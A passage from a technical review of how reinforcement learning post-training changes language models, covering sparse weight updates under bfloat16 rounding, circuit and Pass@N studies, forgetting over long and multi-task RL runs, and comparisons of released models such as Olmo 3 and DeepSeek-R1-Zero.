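
The objection doesn't overturn the finding that RL makes small updates, but such updates may not be specific to RL. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL needs low learning rates because large changes destabilize it, and their GRPO runs became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. SFT tolerates higher rates, so developers use them. In a study of robot models, *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) links sparse updates to any method that limits how far training can move the model, including a cautious form of SFT. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that useful updates are small in post-training generally, because the best float32 learning rates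 are far below those at which all bfloat16 weights begin to change.

### Sending only the visible changes

Miahi and Belilovsky used the rounding effect to save bandwidth in RL training. Large RL systems update the model on some machines and generate answers with it on others, which need the new weights after every update or every few updates. For a model with 7 billion parameters in bfloat16, sending all the weights takes 14 gigabytes each time. They instead sent only the weights whose bfloat16 value had changed, along with their positions. In a live run over the public internet, this reduced the average transfer to 108 megabytes, about 130 times smaller, and the receiving machines reconstructed the weights exactly.

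Hu and colleagues found that over 98% of weights stayed the same in each update, in models from 8 to 671 billion parameters. When they trained agents, only 0.70% of the weights changed per update. Sending only the changed weights produced reward curves over 500 steps that were almost indistinguishable from those of a run that sent every weight.

These systems also show that the hidden changes can't affect behavior until they become visible, since the copies that generate answers never receive them and still acquire the new skill. In a finished bfloat16 model, everything the model learned from RL comes from changes to a minority of the weights. But Shenfeld and colleagues' float32 models performed just as well when nearly all the weights had changed, so RL does not seem to work because the changes are sparse.

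### Sparsity over a training run

The 99% figures refer to single updates, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared the beginning and end of whole runs. If each update changed a random 0.6% of the weights, 45% would have changed after 100 updates and 95% after 500. The share of changed weights actually grows much more slowly because the same weights keep changing. By the tenth update in Hu and colleagues' GRPO run, over 70% of the weights changed in an update had already changed in an earlier one. Weights close to a rounding boundary may be flipping back and forth.

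Sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, still declines with training. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one PRIME run through 21 saved checkpoints, and sparsity fell quickly at first and then leveled off near 80%. They also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by RL directly from a pretrained base model, had 86.0% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps, more than twenty times as many steps as PRIME. They conjecture from this that training length affects sparsity mainly early on.

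The comparison with R1-Zero is weak evidence for a plateau, because that model is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter PRIME model. Within one model family in the same study, 81.4% of the weights were unchanged at 8 billion parameters and 95.2% at 70 billion. Hu and colleagues also found the highest sparsity in their largest model. R1-Zero could have lost much of its sparsity over 8,000 steps and still be sparser than a small model.

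Other results suggest that longer training changes more weights. Zhu and colleagues measured five RL models that had started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two ProRL models, which were trained for an unusually long time (more than 3,000 steps), had 38.4% and 36.3% of their weights unchanged, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% for the other three. The ProRL models also trained on more varied data, and one used a different algorithm, so length may not explain the whole difference. In a separate run, they found that the share of changed weights was still growing between steps 240 and 1,200.

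Rounding would also produce a leveling-off, even if there were no real limit. If a weight's steps point in random directions, its distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a typical weight near 0.02 would need about 3,700 such steps to reach the next bfloat16 value, compared with 62 if every step pointed the same way. Changes would appear quickly at first, in small weights and in those that training pushes consistently, and then more and more slowly. A run of a few hundred steps is too short to distinguish this slowdown from a true plateau.

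### Whether RL changes particular weights

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but argue that the updates also follow a real pattern. They note that common RL software keeps the master weights in float32, so precision can't be the whole explanation. In their account, on-policy training keeps each step small, the structure of the pretrained model steers the step toward certain weights, and rounding hides the changes to the others. Hu and colleagues adopt this explanation, and *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends it to a related training method.

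The evidence for steering is that different runs change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared the changed weights in one layer between each pair of the five runs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The overlap was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against roughly 0.43 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues had earlier found that when two runs differed only in random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance.

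Rounding could explain at least some of this overlap. A small weight needs only a small update to change its rounded value, and runs that start from the same model start with the same small weights. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that RL changes small weights more often than chance would predict.

One experiment rotated the weights in some layers, without changing the model's output, to try to isolate the effect of the model's structure. After RL, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in the rotated layers and stayed high in the others. But the rotation also changes which positions hold small weights, so either the model's structure or the positions of its small weights could explain the result.

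Comparing the directions in each weight matrix depends less on rounding. A matrix stretches some inputs much more than others, and the directions it stretches most have the largest influence on its output. In Qwen3-8B, Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotated these directions, while SFT rotated them substantially. They report the same contrast for the two Qwen3-14B models with similar math performance. This is stronger evidence than the sparsity figures that RL disturbs the original network less than SFT does.

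### The circuit study

Attention heads move information between tokens, and the group of components a model uses for a task is called a circuit. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked which heads a model uses for a task and whether it still uses them after fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, as Shenfeld and colleagues had done, and looked for circuits in the starting model, an SFT model and an RL model.

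The search works by swapping activations between two prompts:

1. Take a chemistry question and an altered version, for example one that asks about a different molecule.
2. Run the model on both and record the output of every attention head.
3. Run the original question again, but replace each head's output with a mixture, (1 − m) × original + m × altered, where m is between 0 and 1 and differs for each head.
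4. Adjust the values of m to make a chosen target answer as likely as possible, with a penalty on their sum so that as few heads as possible are swapped.

The circuit consists of the heads whose m ends up near 1. Of the 576 heads, it contained 297 in the starting model, about 265 in the SFT model and 296 in the RL model. The RL model's circuit included about 68% of the heads in the starting model's circuit, and the SFT model's included 52%. The two methods kept similar shares of the original circuit when the models had learned little of the new task, but at the highest accuracies RL kept 15.8 percentage points more.

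Some of this overlap would be expected by chance. The RL circuit contains 51.4% of all heads, so a random selection of that size would include 51.4% of the original circuit on average. The SFT circuit contains 46.0% of all heads. The overlap is therefore about 17 points above chance for RL and only about 6 for SFT. Either SFT replaced most of the circuit, or the search gives somewhat different results each time. Running the search twice on the starting model would show how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed, but the paper reports no such test.

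The team found circuits only for chemistry questions, which belong to the new task. A circuit for instruction following or common sense could have changed in either model without the search detecting it, so the study offers only indirect evidence about old abilities. The team acknowledges that it tested one model, examined only attention heads and used few tasks.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the RL model had a larger KL divergence from the starting model than the SFT model did, yet forgot less. They measured KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' forgetting law concerns KL on the new task's prompts, so the result does not contradict that law. It does not contradict Luo and colleagues' bound either, which allows a large drift on old tasks without any loss of accuracy.

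The training order may also explain the larger KL. According to the methods section, the team trained the SFT model first and then continued from it with RL, so the RL model's distance from the starting model would include whatever SFT had already added. If so, the circuit result would mean that RL restored heads SFT had dropped, rather than preserving them from the start. But the paper also plots both methods starting from the complete original circuit, as if each had begun with the original model. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A clean test would train both models separately from the same starting point.

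### Few changed weights can still change behavior

The number of weights that RL changes is a poor guide to the effect of those changes. Even if RL left 95% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model exactly as they were, it would still change 400 million. For example, if a neuron computes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs that all equal 1, raising every weight by 0.00001 increases its output by about 0.04, and so does raising a single weight by 0.04.

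Zhu and colleagues' rotations change the numbers throughout a weight matrix, but a matching rotation elsewhere cancels them out, so the model's behavior is identical. Conversely, a small change can have a large effect. Zhu and colleagues cite a report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that training a very small add-on to each weight matrix can match ordinary RL. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest such add-on has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. If so few numbers can hold a new reasoning skill, a small update might also be enough to change how a model responds to a moral question.

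The retraining experiment also implies that the large share of unchanged weights did not keep the model's behavior as it was, because the weights that changed were enough to produce all the improvement in mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only reasoning, science and mathematics, so their results don't show whether those weights also changed the model's tone, preferences or judgments.

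## What happens as RL runs grow longer

Most of the evidence that RL preserves old abilities comes from short training runs. Chen and colleagues made two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, sampling a fresh batch of 8,192 responses at each step, and continued two of their runs to step 350. By comparison, ProRL, a prolonged RL method that Nvidia researchers published in 2025, runs for about 3,000 steps, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 8,000. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their step counts. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. If so, each equal gain in score requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor.

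Old abilities could suffer in longer runs for three reasons:

- Harder tasks may require a larger move away from the starting model.
- When training proceeds in stages, each stage may stay close to the policy before it while the whole run drifts far from the first one.
- Behavior that training never samples may fade, because no update acts to maintain it.

Researchers have measured parts of all three, mostly in short runs or in chains of tasks. The claim that the losses add up over thousands of steps is an inference, because the comparisons of forgetting stop much earlier. A direct test would measure one model's old abilities at intervals through a run of that length.

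### Runs past a few hundred steps

Cheng and colleagues extended their runs to see whether early results predict later ones. They fitted curves to a Qwen model's scores on five benchmarks up to step 200, then checked the predictions against scores up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. For the model trained on math alone, a curve that rises with the logarithm of compute worked best. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, that curve rises about four points with each doubling of compute. The scores of the model that also trained on code began to level off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for math.

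These results don't show whether the side effects of RL grow as runs get longer, because the five benchmarks cover only math, coding and planning, where the math-trained model had improved. Running all 14 outside benchmarks again at step 350 would show whether its scores on other tasks had fallen further.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model that had already trained for 3,000 steps. With ProRL's 16 responses per prompt, its math performance leveled off at that point and then fell with further training, but with 512 it kept improving. Longer training can therefore damage even the skill it rewards, and in this case the cause was probably too little sampling. The model trained on math, code, science, instruction following and reasoning puzzles, so higher scores in these areas can show learning but not retention.

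### Whether RL extends what a model can do

How much a long run changes a model depends partly on whether RL can teach it anything new. On one view, RL only makes a model more likely to give answers that it could already give. On the other, it can produce abilities that the starting model lacked. Researchers test this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If q is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it within N attempts is

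1 − (1 − q)^N,

and Pass@N is the average of this over all the problems. Large values of N reveal rare successes that ordinary accuracy hides.

Accuracy and Pass@N can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. Averaged over the two, its Pass@1 is 15% and its Pass@1024 is nearly 100%. After RL, it solves the easier problem 80% of the time and the harder one 0.01% of the time, so its Pass@1 rises to 40% but its Pass@1024 falls to 55%.

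Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The RL models did better with one attempt, but their base models matched or beat them with many. They concluded that the base model's range limits what the RL model can do.

Cheng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses per problem and found more varied results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after RL on math. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model must move colored boxes to their targets.

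| Starting model | Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| | AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| | BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | MATH500 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| | AIME 2024 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
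| | AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| | BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Pass@1024 fell in five of the six math comparisons, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the AIME changes are fragile. Each AIME set has 30 problems, and Qwen's result changed by two problems on each. Three of those four changes depended on one to three correct responses out of 1,024. The gains on BoxNet are larger, at 17 problems out of 100 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Gemma's single-attempt accuracy on BoxNet fell, however, because it had fewer correct responses in total, spread over more problems.

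RL can broaden coverage without teaching a model a new method. A strategy that works once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of working at least once in 1,024 samples. If RL makes it work once in 100, at least one success is almost certain, even though the model already had the strategy. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting alone can raise or lower Pass@N in this way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead treats problems newly solved within the same large number of attempts as a sign that the boundary of the model's ability has moved. The disagreement is partly about wording. A language model gives nearly every possible response some probability, so saying it "cannot" solve a problem usually means that its successes are too rare to observe.

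The best evidence that RL can give a model new abilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which uses programming puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 attempts per puzzle. After RL in stages, it solved all of them. The stages matter because ordinary RL learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. *ProRL* had also reported new abilities on puzzles with shapes made of letters, where its base model did poorly.

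Cheng and colleagues' analysis of reasoning methods partly supports both views. The RL model used fewer methods per question, especially on coding questions, but some of its methods were missing from the base model's samples. On one question about finding text patterns, all 16 of the base model's programs compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the RL model's 16 programs used binary search, which is faster. The base model may also have used binary search, but too rarely for it to appear in 16 samples.

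If RL mainly reweights methods the starting model already has, the methods that survive would be largely humanlike, because the pretraining text was largely written by humans. A long run could still eliminate many other humanlike methods. If RL can also add new methods, a long enough run could build some that no human text taught, and the starting model would become a poorer guide to the finished one.

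### Harder tasks and larger changes

The Manufactoria result shows how large the minimum distance −log p can be when the starting success rate p is tiny. If all 128 attempts failed on each of the 100 test puzzles, a total of 12,800 failures, the average success rate was very probably below about 0.023%. A model that now solves the puzzles every time would then have moved by at least 8.4 nats on average.

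RL can also cause large changes on prompts outside its training data. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 times before RL and succeeded 749 times after training only on math. Even if its original success rate was 0.29%, the highest plausible rate given those failures, its distribution of responses to this prompt moved by at least 3.7 nats. Cheng and colleagues chose this extreme case to illustrate an improvement. But if training on math can change answers to a planning problem this much, it could also change answers to a question about values as much.

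Whether models forget more when they move further from their starting point depends partly on measurement. Shenfeld and colleagues found that they did in short runs. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested Mistral and four Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters that had already been through one round of RL for safety. They fine-tuned these models on grade-school math, using a range of learning rates, training for one or two epochs, and updating either all the weights or a small add-on. Rewards for safety and helpfulness fell as KL from the earlier model grew, although the larger models lost less. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in every model.

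For a 200-token answer, 0.3 nats per token is 60 nats in total, far more than the minimum for the Manufactoria puzzles. Grade-school math is also easy for models of this size, so most of that movement probably came from the training settings. A task's difficulty determines the minimum distance a model must move, but the training method can move it much further. Long RL runs on hard tasks could therefore plausibly cause more forgetting, but nobody has measured this by making the tasks harder while keeping the method the same.

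### One task after another

A penalty for moving away from the starting model could limit drift in a long run, but the common algorithms provide little such protection. ProRL periodically resets the model that the penalty uses as its reference, so earlier drift is no longer penalized. When RL moves from task to task, GRPO's penalty usually compares the model with the policy at the start of the current task. Luo and colleagues note that the newer algorithms DAPO and GSPO drop the penalty. On-policy sampling still favors small changes, but only relative to the current model, which may already be far from the pretrained one.

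The clearest evidence of good retention over many stages comes from robotics. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models that turn images and instructions into movements on one simulated manipulation task after another. They took no special measures to prevent forgetting and had no access to earlier tasks. Average forgetting stayed below 2 points in three sets of tasks. It also stayed low when they changed the task order, camera position or lighting, when they used other robot models, and over a chain of 30 tasks.

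The models also kept skills that the training did not target. In one set of tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on tasks outside the training sequence rose from 51.5% to 57.1%.

This result required three conditions: on-policy RL, a large pretrained model, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

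W = W₀ + BA.

The team removed each condition in turn on one set of tasks. Forgetting is the fall in success on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Training setup | Final success on trained tasks | Change from the starting model | Forgetting | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, large model, LoRA | 81.2% | +24.3 | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| SFT instead of RL | 29.9% | −27.0 | 78.7 | 1.1% |
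| A 12-million-parameter model | 13.1% | −53.7 | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3% | −49.6 | 40.9 | 0.0% |

On-policy RL alone was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The run without LoRA is hard to interpret because the model ended with almost no success on any task, including those it was being trained on. Training may have become unstable. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the runs to uneven changes across the network, since full training altered some layers in far more independent directions than others. But the total change was also about ten times larger with full training than with LoRA by one measure, the nuclear norm, and this could be a simpler explanation for the damage.

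The same algorithm causes more forgetting on sequences of other tasks than in the robot experiments. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting under GRPO over ten image-classification tasks was 23.2 points with 4 responses per prompt and 19.7 with 10, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 5 points on each figure. On five object-detection tasks, forgetting was 6.7 points when the model reasoned before answering and 13.1 when it didn't. Luo and colleagues measured a fall of 10.9 points over five tasks, which is also far larger than in the robot experiments.

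The difference probably comes from how much the tasks had in common and how much the models had to learn. The robot tasks all used the same kind of camera images and the same set of movements, and the starting model already succeeded at 57% of them. Luo and colleagues' tasks were less familiar to their model, which started out performing poorly on them and assigned low probability to the correct answers. A long training run may therefore resemble the robot chain if it covers familiar skills, or Luo and colleagues' experiment if it keeps introducing unfamiliar ones.

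Another approach is to make a model robust before later training begins. Ordinary RL maximizes the average reward of the current policy, regardless of how much a small change to the policy would reduce it. Suppose one policy earns 0.8 on every answer, and another earns 1 on 85% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Ordinary RL favors the second policy, whose average is 0.85. But later training that shifts this policy by a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats could raise its failure rate from 15% to 33% and cut its average reward to 0.67. The first policy would still earn 0.8 if later training reweighted its answers, because they all earn the same reward.

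Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, FRPO, trains for the worst average reward within a fixed KL distance of the policy. In practice, for each prompt it maximizes

−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)],

where r is the reward and the average is over the model's own responses. A small λ gives low-reward responses more weight, and a very large λ turns the formula back into the ordinary average. After further training on code, math models that had gone through FRPO were 22% more accurate on MATH, a set of competition problems, than models that had gone through GRPO. The method also reduced the loss of safety behavior.

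These experiments suggest that ordinary RL leaves recently learned behavior fragile. The protected behavior came from a training reward, though, and FRPO needs a reward for anything it protects. Developers could use it for safety or math, but there is no obvious reward for all the habits a model learned from human text.

### Behavior that training never samples

Training on a model's own responses doesn't protect its behavior on prompts or in situations that training never reaches. Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues showed this in 2024 with agents that played computer games, including NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge. The pretrained agents could already play some later parts of a game well, but RL started them at the beginning, so at first they practiced only the early parts. The updates during that time changed the weights that the later skills depended on, and by the time the agents reached the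 later parts, they had lost much of their skill there. Methods designed to protect old skills largely prevented the loss.

Later work suggests that this problem is smaller in large models. In Hu and colleagues' robot experiments, the large model improved on tasks it never practiced, while the 12-million-parameter model lost all of its success on them. The team estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the updates for a new task disturbed directions that mattered to the pretrained skills. The figure was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. They attribute the difference to the many directions in which training can move a network with billions of weights without affecting much else. This is encouraging for language models, but the robot model's new tasks closely resembled its old ones, whereas solving equations has less in common with chatting with someone who is upset.

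RL can also lose behavior on the prompts it trains on. In the earlier example, a prompt has two right answers, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and one wrong answer. Liu and colleagues derive what a single update does when the model samples only some of the answers. If the batch contains the wrong answer and only the more common right answer, the total probability of right answers rises, but the rarer right answer becomes less likely. If the batch also contains the rarer right answer, its probability rises too. The rarer answer is missing from 19% of batches of 16 samples but is almost never missing from a batch of 512. Much rarer answers can be missing even from a batch of 512, as in the starvation effect that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe.

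Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. Some correct tokens lost probability during training when batches were small, but all of them gained probability when batches were very large. They infer that enough sampling lets RL acquire new knowledge "without forgetting the old". But the old knowledge in the simulation was other correct answers to the same question, so the result doesn't show whether a model would keep its knowledge of other subjects. Real responses also contain hundreds of tokens or more, so no batch could sample every good response.

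Training can make a model lose a common method even in the domain it trained on. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen base model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts (37%), and at least one of the successful programs sorted the numbers first. The version trained on math and code never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. The base model had succeeded too often for rarity to explain the loss. Training had moved the model toward slower methods on that problem, possibly because they had earned rewards on others. Across all 377 programming problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. The trained model solved 12 problems that the base model never had, but it never solved 22 that the base model had solved at least once.

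Agents that work through many steps also risk making choices that are too uniform. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions using text and images, reports that this can happen late in training, while reward stops improving. Variety in choices is usually measured by entropy, and small drops add up over many steps. If an agent makes 50 decisions per task and the entropy of each falls from 0.5 to 0.4 nats, the entropy of the whole sequence falls by 5 nats. This cuts the effective number of different sequences by a factor of about 150, so the agent can no longer practice most of what it used to try.

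When entropy keeps falling and reward plateaus, *Long-MDR* returns to the last version of the model saved before the collapse, then continues training with a lower learning rate and a larger bonus for varied choices. Both signals are measured on the training tasks, so they would not detect forgetting on prompts the model never trains on, such as ordinary conversation.

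## Observations of released and frontier models

Few researchers have tested old abilities throughout a long RL run, but companies have released many models that went through full post-training, the fine-tuning stages after pretraining. Researchers can compare these models with the models they were fine-tuned from, and companies sometimes report how a model's behavior changed during development. These observations cover larger models and more training than the controlled experiments, but causes are harder to identify because developers vary the data, the method and the amount of training all at once.

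The broadest comparison of released models finds no clear difference in forgetting between RL and SFT. In an open model family with checkpoints from every stage, most of the change occurs during SFT. For the most heavily trained models, companies have reported new behaviors after RL, but not how much of the old behavior remained.

### Counting answers lost and gained

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) compares nearly 30 trained models with their starting models on about 100 sets of questions. It compares answers question by question because a model that forgets one fact and learns another has the same average score as before. Forgetting (F) is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterward. Backward transfer (BT) is the share that changed from wrong to right.

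Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After training, it gets 15 of those wrong and 12 of the other 20 right. F is 15% and BT is 12%, but the score falls only three points, to 77.

Some of these changes are luck, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the lucky changes from both F and BT:

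(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1),

where a and b are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of options. In the example this is 0.20 × 0.23 / 3, or about 1.5%, which leaves 13.5% forgetting and 10.5% backward transfer.

The correction is probably too small. For example, a model that knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest with a 75% error rate would score 80%. If it takes the same test twice and guesses afresh each time, 5% of the questions will change from right to wrong by chance. The formula removes only 1.3 points of this because it uses the model's average error rate of 20% instead of the error rate on guesses. An unchanged model could therefore appear to have forgotten 3.7% of the questions.

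Real models often repeat their guesses, which reduces the noise. Harmon and colleagues found the same overall trends with a stricter count that includes only questions on which two runs of each model agree. Still, a difference of a point or two between models means little.

### RL and SFT models from the same starting point

The study covers four kinds of training: further pretraining on code or math, instruction tuning, reasoning training from a base model, and reasoning training from a model that already follows instructions. Reasoning training can use SFT, RL or both. When Harmon and colleagues grouped the reasoning models by method, they found "negligible" differences in forgetting between SFT and RL. They suggest that the range of the training data matters more than the method.

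Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) give figures for each model in their preprint. The table shows some of the most useful comparisons, as percentages of questions after correcting for guessing.

| Starting model | Trained model | Main method | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B base | Qwen2.5 Instruct | Instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B base | R1-Distill | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 6.0 | 10.0 |
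| Qwen2.5 32B base | QwQ | RL | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | R1-Distill | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | RL (GRPO) | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| QwQ 32B | INTELLECT-2 | RL | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Among the 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ lost slightly less than the other two, but the gap was about the size of the noise. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the GRPO model lost more than twice as much as the SFT model, the reverse of the usual result. The GRPO model often ignored the instructions and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Its loss shrank when another language model extracted its answers, so part of the loss was due to answer format.

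INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence that RL preserves nearly everything. It lost and gained almost equal shares, as noise alone would produce, and it hardly improved at the math it trained on. Harmon and colleagues suspect that it barely changed. Its starting model, QwQ, had also already been through RL, so the comparison leaves out anything QwQ lost earlier.

RL and SFT are also hard to separate in these models. QwQ's RL probably followed some supervised training, and the published paper classes OpenThinker3, another reasoning model, as SFT in its main text but as RL in an appendix. The finding of no difference therefore doesn't contradict the controlled experiments, which mostly used narrow SFT data, while developers of released models often use broad mixtures. Harmon and colleagues found that narrow data caused more forgetting. Of two models trained from the same Qwen model, the 7-billion-parameter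 Nemotron, which trained on code, lost 17.7%, while OpenThinker, which trained on more varied data, lost 12.6%.

Forgetting varied by subject, whatever the training method. All three models trained from Qwen2.5 32B lost between 15% and 19% of the questions in the "Culture" category but less than 5% in math, even though their overall scores improved. The "Culture" category contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on movie recommendations. The base model also saw worked examples before each question and the trained models did not, which may account for some of the loss. The result suggests that a model can improve overall while losing familiarity with ordinary human interests, but two tasks can't show how common this is.

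### Open checkpoints, stage by stage

Developers can show the effect of each training stage by releasing the model after it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models whose post-training has separate SFT, preference-training and RL stages. One branch, RL-Zero, applies RL directly to the base model.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied how varied the 7-billion-parameter models' answers are. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between answers. The table shows how each stage changed this diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

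| Branch | SFT | Preference training (DPO) | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The base model's range of answers comes from the range of human text, so the table is some of the best evidence that RL from a base model can leave prior behavior largely in place. It also suggests that most of the narrowing in ordinary released models happens before the RL stage. *CapTrack*, an earlier study of a similar pipeline, also found that instruction fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than preference training, and that preference training partly reversed the losses.

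The RL-Zero and Think models are hard to compare fairly because they differ in both accuracy and amount of training data. On grade-school math, the RL-Zero models answered 49% to 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. RL-Zero kept the base model's variety, but it also learned little of this task. Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples from two other models, while RL used about 105,000 prompts. A fair test would compare the branches at equal accuracy, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with their frontiers.

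Creative writing shows the same trade-off. Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's variety in stories, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero, whose RL had no reward for better stories, kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

The effect of RL also depends on the training stage before it. RL slightly increased the variety of Think's answers, which SFT had already made very uniform. In Instruct, the same kind of RL removed 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school math. A late RL stage may therefore look harmless because an earlier stage has already removed most of the diversity.

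Diversity is also an imperfect measure of retention, because some of the base model's variety consists of wrong answers that training is meant to remove. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct answers only. About 83% of the diversity loss remained on instruction following, so most of it was real narrowing, but only 38% remained on one set of programming problems. A KL divergence would also show whether the remaining answers are the ones the base model preferred, which these figures do not.

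### Knowledge that remains but affects answers differently

A model's internal state can contain information that its answers don't use. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of Olmo 3 than on the base model, at 7 and 32 billion parameters and regardless of the number of training labels. Post-training therefore did not erase information about truth and may have made it easier to extract.

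*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers in six open base models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Their d′, the distance in standard deviations between a judge's average evidence for the two kinds of text, fell by 0.34. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change came during SFT.

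Post-training improved the answers on another task, judging whether statements containing a negation are true. Several base models had represented the truth accurately but answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. The results fit the idea that post-training changes how a model uses its internal representations more than it changes the representations themselves. This is only partly reassuring for retention, because people interact with a model's answers, and a model could keep an accurate representation of human moral views, for instance, but stop acting on it.

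### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest public case of heavy RL on a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. The paper attributes the mixing to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on several languages, especially English and Chinese.

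The model therefore lost some of its consistency in using one language at a time, as most human documents do, but it didn't learn a new language. The reward was for solving problems, so it didn't favor keeping to one language. If this is the explanation, R1-Zero is a case of RL eroding humanlike behavior that doesn't affect the reward, even though Mukherjee and colleagues found that most of its weights looked unchanged.

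Longer answers could produce the same symptom even if the model were no more likely to switch languages at each token. If the base model had a 0.01% chance of switching at each token, about 2% of its 200-token answers would contain a switch, compared with 63% of its 10,000-token answers. RL on reasoning often makes answers much longer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need both models' per-token switching rates on the same problems, which the developers' description does not include.

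R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, shows why a finished model's style is poor evidence of retention. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), its developers alternated between the two methods:

1. They used SFT on a collection of reasoning examples, including some from R1-Zero that people had filtered and corrected.
2. They used GRPO with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. They used SFT again, for two epochs on about 800,000 examples, many of them written by the model from the previous step.

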